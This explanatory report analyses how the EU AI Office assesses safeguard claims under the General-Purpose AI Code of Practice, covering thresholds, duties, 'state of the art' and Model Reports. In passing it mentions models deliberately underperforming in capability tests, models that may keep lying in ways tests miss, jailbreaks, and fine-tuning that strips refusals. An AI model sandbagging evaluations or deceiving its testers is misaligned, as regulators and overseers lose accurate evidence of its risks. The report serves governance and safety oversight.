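# How the EU AI Office checks safeguard claims under the general-purpose AI Code of Practice

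## The AI Act's duties, the Code of Practice and the AI Office

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Much of the Act covers AI systems, the finished products that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A smaller part covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which such products run, and places its heaviest duties on the companies that develop the most advanced ones. These companies must limit large-scale risks from their models and be able to show that they do. Several of the largest, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have chosen to show this through a voluntary rulebook, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Under the Code, they send a confidential report on each model to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The AI Office then has to work out whether the safeguards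 in the report are as good as the company claims.

### Which models count

According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Many models meet this test, but the heavier duties apply only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model belongs to that class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training compute passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must notify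 the Commission of such a model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the AI Act's definition of "systemic risk", which has three parts. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The European Commission describes systemic risk more simply as large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact.

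Compute is a crude stand-in for all this. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They also warned there that the 10^25 threshold might soon no longer single out the most advanced models, since some estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, or at least to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. For the AI Office, reading a dozen providers' reports closely is a very different task from reading hundreds.

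### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55(1) of the Act gives the provider of such a model four duties. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry them out. The Code supplies that detail for companies that sign it.

- **Evaluate the model.** Under the Code this can mean sets of questions, red-teaming (testers attack the model to make it misbehave) or human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.
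- **Assess and mitigate systemic risk.** A signatory defines in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may proceed with the model only if the risk stays within that level. CSET points out the catch: the provider picks the level. Fixing it beforehand at least makes it harder to move the line just before a launch.
- **Report serious incidents.** The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A signatory has two days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.
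- **Secure the model.** This covers theft and unauthorised access, and extends to the physical infrastructure. At a minimum the Code has signatories plan for insiders and for an outside group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if it is less capable than some model that anyone can already download.

The duties come from the Act, so they bind every provider of such a model, whether or not it has signed anything.

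### What signing the Code does

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), with several rounds of comment from providers, civil society and other specialists. Two of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, Safety and Security, covers safeguards and applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. On 1 August 2025 the Commission gave its opinion that the Code meets the Act's requirements, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, also confirmed that the Code is adequate.

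"Adequate" here means that a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Under *Article 55*, a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a provider complies with the Act, applies only to providers that follow European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards, and only as far as those standards cover the duties. CSET was therefore wrong to write in July 2025 that the Code's signatories would get this presumption. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the adoption of the standards at August 2027 or later. Providers can use the Code in the meantime, but the opening objectives of the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

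Without a presumption of conformity, the AI Office can treat a signatory's report as evidence and is free to find it unconvincing. A presumption would require the Office to assume that a compliant provider meets its duties unless it found grounds to conclude otherwise.

In practice, though, CSET was not far off. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises that enforcement for companies that adhere to the Code will focus on monitoring that adherence, and that these companies will receive "increased trust" for their openness. The AI Office will therefore mostly check whether a signatory follows the Code, which is a narrower question than whether its model is safe. This makes the Code's wording much more important than one would expect of a voluntary text.

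In the same FAQ, the Commission also accepted that signatories might need time to put every measure in place, especially for cybersecurity. It promised to treat them as acting in good faith rather than as having broken their commitments, and set no end date for this. It justified the leniency by saying that the Code had only just appeared, which was a good reason in the summer of 2025 but is a weaker one now.

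### Who signed and who did not

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatory companies in September 2026, with xAI in a separate note. The best-known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The rest are mostly smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Pleias. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 early signatories, so the list has become shorter. The Commission does not explain why, but a signatory may withdraw at any time.

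Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, one of the Code's three. Its safeguards therefore come under the same chapter as those of OpenAI and Google, but it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The Commission's list does not show which chapters the other 21 signatories signed, so it is not certain that all of them signed Safety and Security. For many of them this would hardly matter, because a company that has no model in the top class and no plans for one may sign that chapter but does not need to.

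Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, and it was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also reported the US administration's complaint that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

A provider that has a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk on the EU market is bound by Article 55 even if it refuses to sign the Code. It must then demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The provider has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they fulfil the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with the Code's and explains the differences. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for non-signatories, though they can argue that a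 different measure works equally well.

The Commission warns in its FAQ that companies that do not sign the Code may also get more requests for information, and for access to test their models, at every stage of a model's life. It explains that the Office will know less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to models after release. Whether this becomes a burden depends on how often the Office uses its powers, and the warning does not commit it to any particular action.

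### The AI Office and the timetable

The Commission holds the legal powers and exercises them through the AI Office, which is not an independent agency. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Office supervises those whose provider also made the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

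Nearly everything that providers must file about their most advanced models goes to the AI Office: notifications, incident reports, signatories' reports on their models, and non-signatories' accounts of how they intend to comply. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to keep the application of the Code consistent. It therefore helps companies apply the Code and may later have to investigate the same companies for not applying it. This is fairly common in regulation and helps the Office understand what providers find difficult, but it also means the Office is in regular contact with the providers' side of the argument.

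Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it uses in enforcement, because providers' own criteria and know-how still partly determine what counts as compliance or as frontier safety. Hers is an opinion piece, but the Code supports her argument on at least one point, since it lets each signatory define its own acceptable level of risk.

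Providers of general-purpose AI models have had to comply with their duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, the date set by Article 113(b) (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). For the first year, the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or fine anyone (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Those powers began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the intervening year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office on meeting the rules.

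Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the AI Act. That deadline applies to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were all on the EU market by July 2025, when the Code's drafters named them as examples of the most advanced models. Models released on or after 2 August 2025 have to comply from the day of release.

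### Safeguards and the four risks

A safeguard is a measure that reduces a model's risks. The Code divides safeguards into safety mitigations and security mitigations. For example, a developer uses a safety mitigation when it trains a chatbot to refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and a security mitigation when it lets only a few employees access the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Neither is much use alone, because a thief with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and guarding the weights doesn't stop a customer from persuading the model to answer. Other safety mitigations in the Code include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and staged access, where vetted users get a new model before the public does.

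The risk determines what a safeguard has to achieve. Signatories must look for systemic risks of any kind, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, but the Code obliges all of them to assess four in particular.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is the danger that a model makes it significantly easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident with them significantly worse. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for instance when the model finds vulnerabilities and writes code to exploit them. Harmful manipulation is the strategic use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what large populations, or people who make high-stakes decisions, believe or do.

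For these four systemic risks, a signatory must also set measurable tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

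## What "state of the art" means in the Code

Detailed rules for a fast-moving technology can be out of date before they take effect, and vague ones leave companies unsure what to do. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, from the think tank interface, describes this as a classic problem for regulators. The AI Act avoids outdated detail by using broad terms such as "state of the art", which the experts who drafted the Code had to turn into something companies could work with. The Code mostly applies that standard to how a company assesses its model and tests its safeguards, and has a different standard for the safeguards themselves.

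### Three linked definitions

The Code's glossary defines three terms that build on one another. *Best practice* means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time". *State of the art* means the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice. A measure is *appropriate* if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing a systemic risk, whether it comes from best practice, the state of the art, or something "more innovative" than the state of the art.

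Suppose all the big developers use a small second model to block prompts that ask for help with a pathogen. If they agree that this is the best method, the filter is best practice. Then a university group publishes a filter that catches many of the disguised requests the usual one misses, and other researchers get the same result. The new filter is state of the art, even if no company uses it yet. A developer that tries an unproven technique of its own, beyond anything in the published research, is doing something more innovative than the state of the art.

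A measure at any of these levels can be "appropriate", but only if it achieves its purpose. Best practice is probably the lowest level that can qualify, since the definition includes nothing below it.

It is hard to see how measures on the top step could go beyond the forefront of a field, unless the forefront means what researchers have already shown to work and the innovative measures are still unproven. On that reading, the steps are ordered from familiar to new, and a new safeguard can easily be worse than an old one. The Code explicitly mentions effectiveness only in its definitions of "appropriate" and "best practice", and for best practice, providers judge it themselves.

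### Where the Code requires the state of the art

| What the signatory does | Standard | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its Framework and keeps it current | State of the art, and "at least" that after updates | Commitment 1, Measures 1.1 and 1.3 |
| Evaluates the model | At least state of the art | Measure 3.2 |
| Models how a risk could turn into harm | At least state of the art | Measure 3.3 |
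| Estimates how likely and how severe the harm is | At least state of the art | Measure 3.4 |
| Draws out the model's full abilities during tests | At least state of the art | Appendix 3.2 |
| Tests how well its safeguards work | At least state of the art | Appendix 3.3 |
| Compares a new model with an older, safe one | At least state-of-the-art benchmarks | Appendix 2.2 |
| Puts safety mitigations in place | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust | Measure 5.1 |
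| Puts security mitigations in place | Appropriate to its security goal | Measure 6.2 |

The words "at least" allow a signatory to do something more innovative, but they rule out mere best practice. A company that tests its model exactly as its competitors do therefore does not satisfy the Code. Taken literally, this is absurd, because once every provider adopts the best available test and accepts it as the best, the test becomes best practice and using it is no longer enough.

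The requirement is also less demanding in places than it sounds. A signatory must use state-of-the-art methods to estimate a risk, but it may express the estimate as a single word such as "moderate", which alone doesn't show how good the method was.

The "state of the art" standard is stricter for what the Code calls model elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. A model may do badly in a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little computing time, or because it deliberately underperformed. Signatories must use techniques that minimise both risks, and must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could. A company worried about well-equipped criminals therefore can't rely on a few questions in a chat window to show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

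How thoroughly a company must test a safeguard depends on how much it relies on that safeguard to keep risk acceptable. If a model is too weak to help anyone with a pathogen, the company needs little evidence that its filter works. If the model could help, and the filter is the main reason for calling the risk acceptable, the company must test the filter thoroughly. The tests must cover jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove them.

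Not every test has to be of this quality. During development, signatories can run lighter, often automated checks that need not follow the detailed rules in Appendix 3, and they investigate further if the results warrant it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) cites this arrangement in its account of proportionate testing. Recital (c) of the Code states the general principle that the degree of scrutiny should match the risk.

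### The standard for the safeguards themselves

Under Measure 5.1, signatories implement safety mitigations that are appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so a safeguard that fails too easily under attack cannot be appropriate, however advanced it is.

How robust a safeguard needs to be depends partly on how the company releases the model. If customers can only reach the model through the company's servers, filters and monitoring back up its refusal training. If they can download the weights, they can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing, so refusal training that would be adequate on the company's servers could be nearly useless.

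The Code gives more detail on security mitigations than on safety mitigations. For security, the signatory names the attackers it intends to keep out, and the Code lists concrete measures for doing so, such as multi-factor authentication and encryption of the weights. Someone checking a company's security can start from this list, although the signatory can replace many of the measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective. For safety mitigations, such as filters, the Code gives eight examples, none of them compulsory, so a checker has to start by deciding what counts as "appropriate".

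Recitals explain the thinking behind a legal text and guide its interpretation. According to Recital (a), appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

The word "often" leaves a company room to argue that its case is different. The exception for less advanced methods is narrow, and it suits tests better than safeguards. A simple test may be enough to show that a weak model knows nothing useful about nerve agents, but a filter on a capable model usually only lowers the risk. Recital (a) therefore counts against a company that relies on an ordinary filter to make a dangerous model acceptable, and the company would need to explain convincingly why something less than the state of the art is enough.

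The AI Act applies the phrase to evaluation. Article 55(1)(a), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The Code broadly does the same, but it may be stricter about the tests. A protocol usually becomes standard once people in the field have accepted it, which sounds closer to what the Code calls best practice than to state of the art. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that a well-established test satisfies the Act, while a signatory has promised to go at least one step further.

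The higher standard may also apply to safeguards through a signatory's Framework, which must be state of the art and describes the safeguards the company will need at each risk tier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, interprets this commitment as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. If that is right, a Framework that plans only for ordinary safeguards could breach the Code before anyone applies Measure 5.1. The Code doesn't settle the point, but it requires signatories reviewing their Frameworks to check whether the measures are appropriate for the risks, which suggests the more flexible standard.

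### Who sets the yardstick

The definition of best practice lets the companies under supervision set part of their own standard. If the few companies with models in the top class all accept a cheap filter that lets harmful content through as the best available, it becomes best practice, whatever outside researchers think of it. The state of the art then only has to go beyond that filter.

The meaning of "accepted" is also unclear. The glossary has no rule for how many providers must agree, or for what happens when they don't. The definition covers all providers of such models, so Meta's opinion would count even though Meta refused to sign. Providers also keep many details of their safeguards secret, and their competitors can hardly accept methods they don't know about. The AI Office receives reports from all the signatories with models in this class, so it may know better than any of them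 which methods they have in common.

The standard is not entirely circular, though, because academics and other outsiders can move the forefront without the providers' consent. A safeguard also has to be suitable for its purpose, which universal use doesn't guarantee.

Recital (f) also helps, because it shifts the focus from what other companies do to what a measure achieves. If a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety with a more efficient method, that method should count as advancing the state of the art. The recital also encourages precision, such as a safeguard that blocks help with biological weapons but leaves the model useful for biomedical research. Companies can use the recital in their own favour, because it is easy to claim that a more efficient filter works just as well. A lot therefore depends on how seriously the AI Office takes the word "demonstrate".

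Another reply is that, under recital (i), everyone is to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. This rules out the absurd reading that a good test stops counting as state of the art once everybody uses it. It also gives the AI Office grounds to reject a common industry practice that does little about the risk. The recital also ties interpretation of the Code to any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act, so the Office could clear up some of the vagueness itself. Until it does, knowing what a filter is for is not much help in choosing between two filters.

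The glossary also doesn't fix a date for judging whether a method is state of the art. A method could be at the forefront when a company runs its tests and behind it by the time the AI Office reads the results. In August 2025, METR's template had a single risk tier for cyberattacks, for models that could solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. By November, METR had added a tier at 40 hours. That may partly be METR filling in a draft, but it gives an idea of how quickly such a document can need revision. Signatories must review their Frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate.

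The Code gives signatories a much clearer prompt to repeat an old test when evaluation methods improve than to replace an old safeguard when a better one appears. Its examples of reasons to update a Model Report include a major improvement in evaluation methods, but not the appearance of a better safeguard elsewhere. Signatories must still keep their Frameworks state of the art.

Finally, a safeguard can be the best available and still be too weak. If skilled attackers can get past every known filter within a day, the best one might hold for a few hours longer than the rest. That filter may well be state of the art, but it would not be enough protection for a model that could help to build a biological weapon.

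The Code has a separate test of acceptable risk, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards or switching them off. If the risk is too high, the signatory has to reduce it before going ahead, even if no better safeguards exist. This can mean restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

This is the most convincing of the replies, but it also depends on the companies, because each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The signatory must justify those criteria, and the AI Office can find the justification poor. Even so, providers have a great deal of influence over both best practice, which they decide together, and acceptable risk, which each decides for itself.

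### Attempts to pin the standard down

Companies' practices are the obvious evidence of what counts as best practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared those practices with the measures in the safety chapter of the Code's third draft. The final Code has since replaced that draft, so the mapping is now mainly of historical interest.

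A later table, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), uses the Code's final text. It compares eight developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) with the Code's requirements for safety and security mitigations. The published policies it lists include OpenAI's from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May 2025. Both predate the final Code, so neither company could have used the finished text when writing its policy.

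Comparisons like these are useful evidence, but they can't establish what best practice is. The definition depends on what providers accept as best, and a company may use a safeguard because it is cheap or easy to install. A company may also do more or less than its published policies promise. Surveying companies is also the wrong way to find the forefront, which by definition lies beyond what they generally accept.

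METR instead wrote an example Framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code and secondarily on features that existing company policies share. The November version also draws on SB-53, California's frontier AI transparency law, and has a key that separates material based on the Code or SB-53 from material METR added.

The result is far more specific than the word "appropriate". One tier covers models that could significantly help non-experts to make or use a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. Before releasing such a model, the imaginary developer checks the identity of users who want to use the model's advanced abilities in chemistry and biology, monitors for misuse, and adds refusal training and filters. It also has to verify that, after thousands of hours of attacks, testers have found no universal jailbreak, a single method that gets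 past the safeguards in general.

Yet METR did not endorse its own template. It warned that the safeguards might be insufficient for their tiers. In August it wrote only that the document did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, but by November it wrote, "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art". It also did not believe that the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. For harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, the August version listed some possible safeguards but had only a placeholder for the risk tier. Some of this is ordinary caution about a free template that companies might copy without thinking, but it still suggests that listing sensible safeguards is much easier than writing a list anyone will call state of the art.

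In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for determining the state of the art rather than a list of measures. They point out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify, how to judge competing claims or when to raise expectations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a policy organisation, produced the memo jointly, and The Future Society discussed an early version with experts at a workshop in October 2025.

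Their main argument is that best practice rests on acceptance by providers, so proof that the state of the art goes beyond it has to come from a wider group of experts. The Future Society (2026), in a summary with the same title, explains that anyone can advance the forefront if the claim is robust, for instance because it has passed peer review or independent researchers have reproduced the result.

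This directly answers the worry about circularity, though it depends heavily on the word "beyond". A company could reply that the forefront is in its own laboratories, where much of the relevant work happens, and the glossary doesn't say who decides. But a standard that only the regulated companies could interpret would be very hard to enforce, so the memo's reading seems better.

Eder and colleagues then offer three criteria based on precedents in EU law. The invented university filter from earlier would be *available* if providers could feasibly adopt it now. It would be *proportionate* if it struck the best balance between effectiveness and burden, and a higher or more uncertain risk would justify a heavier burden. It would be *verifiable* if people other than the provider could check that it works.

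Proportionality is the most debatable of these. The Code's definition of the state of the art doesn't mention cost, and if cost counted, a company could argue that the most effective safeguard is too expensive to qualify. The memo counters this with the precautionary principle, which the Code also recognises in recital (g) for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Verifiability is difficult in practice because publishing how a filter works can help people get around it. The Future Society accepts partial disclosure in such cases, at least for showing that a measure is available. Independent checks also take time, and the state of the art may have advanced before they are finished.

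Under the proposed procedure, someone identifies a gap in current measures. Researchers, companies or anyone else then develop ways to fill it and send the evidence to the AI Office. The Office decides whether a measure meets the criteria, with help from the scientific panel if necessary, and announces the new state of the art.

The Future Society recommends that the Office issue guidance on how to judge effectiveness, open secure channels for evidence and collect regular input from existing expert networks. It also recommends having the scientific panel give opinions on disputed claims and creating a register of measures that currently count as state of the art, with restricted access to the sensitive details.

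The register would probably make the most difference in a dispute. Without one, a signatory that relies on a state-of-the-art measure argues for it in its own justification file, which the AI Office has to request. The Office and the company could then spend a long time arguing over where the forefront is before they discuss the safeguard itself. According to The Future Society, the signatories' taskforce can keep providers informed in the meantime, but a register would also inform the outside researchers whom the memo expects to help advance the forefront.

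## What a Model Report must say about safeguards

A signatory argues its case for a particular model in the Model Report. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code set out the report's contents, starting with the model itself. The signatory describes how it built the model, what the model can do, how people use it and which versions are available, including how the safeguards differ between versions. It also supplies the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) and a specification of how the model should behave, with a list of topics on which it should refuse to help.

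This part contains little argument, but it gives the official something to check later. If the specification lists enhancing viruses as a topic to refuse, a tester can ask about it and see whether the model refuses. Differences between versions also matter, because a filter in the company's own chatbot may be missing from the version that other businesses build on.

### The case for releasing the model

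Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory applies the criteria in its own Framework, so the official has to read the Model Report and the Framework together.

The justification has to include the safety margin. The margin must allow for the chance that safeguards fail, that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, or that the tests underestimated its capabilities. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but doesn't say how large it should be. Suppose a company considers a model too risky once it can solve half of a set of hard virology problems, and the new model solves 45%. If better prompting often adds ten percentage points, a margin of five is too small.

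The signatory must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This may be the most useful item in the report for a regulator, because the company commits itself before anything has gone wrong. A tester could check a specific condition, such as more than one jailbreak attempt in a hundred producing usable advice on pathogens. A condition such as "robustness declines significantly" would probably lead to a dispute over what "significantly" means. The Code doesn't rule out vague conditions, and companies have a reason to prefer them because they are harder to enforce.

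Measure 7.2 also covers how the company reached its decision, including whether governments or outside testers had any influence on it.

The risk estimates required by Measure 7.3(1) reveal the most about the safeguards. The signatory must compare the risk "with safety and security mitigations implemented" with the risk when the model is "fully elicited" and shows everything it can do. The text doesn't explicitly say that the safeguards are off in the second case, but the comparison would make little sense otherwise, because refusals would hide some of what the model can do.

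The larger the gap between the two estimates, the more the company relies on its safeguards and the more thoroughly it should have tested them. An official with limited time would do well to check this gap first. But if the estimates are single words, such as "critical" and "moderate", the size of the gap is hard to judge.

### The safeguards and their limitations

Measure 7.3(2) deals with safety mitigations. The signatory has to describe all of them, explain how they fulfil Measure 5.1, and describe their limitations.

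The explanation is the difficult part, because "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" are open to interpretation. A good entry for a filter would name the attacks the company considered, report how well the filter blocked them, and explain why that is enough given how customers access the model. A bad entry would say only that the company takes a multi-layered approach to safety. The Code has no template for these entries, so an official may see both kinds.

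The Code's example of a limitation concerns training a model on examples of its own bad behaviour. Developers sometimes do this to stop the behaviour, but it can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. A model trained not to lie in ways its developers know about may have become honest, or it may still lie in ways their tests miss. Most limitations will be more ordinary, such as a filter that works well in English but badly in Maltese.

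Measure 7.3(3) covers security. The signatory must state which attackers it intends to keep out (its Security Goal). It must then describe all its security mitigations and explain how they meet that goal, including how far they match international standards or other guidance, such as the American research organisation RAND's report on securing model weights. If the signatory has replaced one of the Code's listed measures, it must justify the replacement.

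The security item has no equivalent of the clause on limitations. The drafters may have thought that a written list of a company's security weaknesses would be too dangerous to create, though the AI Office receives other sensitive material. A company must still allow for failures of its security mitigations when it sets its safety margin.

Lastly, the signatory describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and which new safeguards it plans for future models. This gives the official some advance notice, although under recital (d) such plans may change.

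### The evidence in the report

The signatory must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must also explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where possible, how the results compare with human scores.

It also provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can show that a test doesn't measure what the company thinks it does, though five are far too few to check a success rate. For example, an official might find school biology questions in a virology test meant to be expert-level, or see that the scorers counted a refusal as a lack of knowledge. The signatory must also include any longer records of the model at work that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and supply a larger random sample if the AI Office asks.

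The report also covers the access, time and other resources that the testers had. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so if an outside team had only four, an official has reason to doubt its reassuring results. The company can arrange for outside testers to send this information directly to the AI Office, so that it isn't tempted to overstate what it gave them.

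Under Measure 7.4, the signatory attaches any available reports from independent external evaluators and outside security reviewers, but doesn't have to agree with them. Existing confidentiality obligations may limit what it passes on. Companies negotiate their own contracts with testers, so they could use these obligations as an excuse to withhold material. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the signatory must justify this. It can show that the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", an exemption explained below, or that the signatory searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

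### No declaration that safeguards are state of the art

In its Model Report, a signatory must explain how its safeguards fulfil Measure 5.1, which calls for them to be "appropriate". Measures 7.1 to 7.7 do not require the signatory to declare in the report that its safeguards are state of the art. They use that phrase only for new model architectures and methods of evaluation.

Measure 10.1 deals separately with whether a filter is best practice, state of the art or something more innovative, which suggests that the drafters didn't expect companies to declare this in the Model Report. The declaration could still be implied, because a company might have to make it to explain why the filter is appropriate.

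Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep further documentation and provide it to the AI Office on request. This documentation includes detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, whereas the Model Report needs only a description of the mitigations. If a signatory relies on a particular best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative measure to adhere to the Code, the documentation also includes a justification file explaining why it chose that measure.

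A signatory must keep track of its justifications but need not collect them in one place until the AI Office asks. Until then, they may be scattered over emails, meeting notes and design documents. The Code requires signatories to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, but that requirement comes before the passage on justifications, and it isn't clear whether it covers them.

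The Model Report may not contain a claim that the company's filter is the best available, so an official can't rely on comparing the report with the latest research to find a false claim. The report does contain other claims that could be wrong, for example that the filter withstands certain attacks or that the remaining risk is acceptable. To find out why the company chose this filter when a better one was available, the official has to request the justification file.

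The arrangement has merits. A safeguard should be judged by whether it works, and officials don't need a review of the latest research for a model that would be harmless without any filter. But the AI Office first has to suspect that a safeguard is outdated, and it has to do so from a Model Report in which the company doesn't have to discuss alternatives.

The dates of the documents in the file affect how strong they are as evidence. A memo from before the release that compares three filters and explains the choice is decent evidence of why the company chose its filter. An explanation the company wrote after the request may be true, but it could also be a defence its lawyers found for a decision made on cost. The company should have a justification for each safeguard it relies on. If it has none for its main filter, it has broken its commitment under Measure 10.1, however good the filter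 is.

A company may choose to state in its Model Report that a safeguard is state of the art. The AI Office can then ask about that specific claim, and the company can be fined if it gives misleading answers to a formal request.

### Deadlines and updates

The AI Office doesn't approve the Model Report. A signatory only has to provide the report by the time it places the model on the market, so the Office may not receive it until launch day. The Code sets several deadlines after launch.

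| Event | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| It places a model on the market | Provide the report by then, or up to 15 business days late with an interim report |
| It deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the justification | Finish the new assessment and update before releasing the change |
| Something else undermines the justification | Update the report within a reasonable time |
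| The model remains among its most capable | Provide an update at least every six months |
| It has approved an update internally | Give the AI Office access within five business days |

The 15-day delay is available only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification under Measure 7.2 and the information under Measure 7.5, which covers developments that change the wider risk landscape. It does not have to include anything from Measure 7.3. For up to three weeks after a launch, the AI Office may therefore have the signatory's argument that the risks are acceptable but not the full description of the safeguards that argument relies on.

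Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. This can happen when a condition it listed in advance comes true, when the model gains new tools, or when there is a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model from another company. The signatory makes the first judgement about whether any of this is material, but the conditions it listed earlier make it harder to dismiss an inconvenient event.

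A signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified. A company with an unchanged model could therefore go a year without an update while attackers got better at defeating its filter. Measure 7.6 would still require an update once the filter had weakened enough to undermine the justification, but the company would have to notice the weakening first.

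### Models that count as similarly safe

The Code lets signatories compare a new model with a "safe reference model" so that they don't have to repeat all their work for every minor model. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a risk, some duties no longer apply.

A reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with a Model Report at the AI Office. The signatory must know the model well, which the Code assumes if the signatory developed it, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore qualify without a Model Report and with little evidence beyond the absence of known problems.

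To qualify for the exemption, the new model has to meet three conditions. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about. The model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no known difference, such as the removal of a filter or another change in the safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

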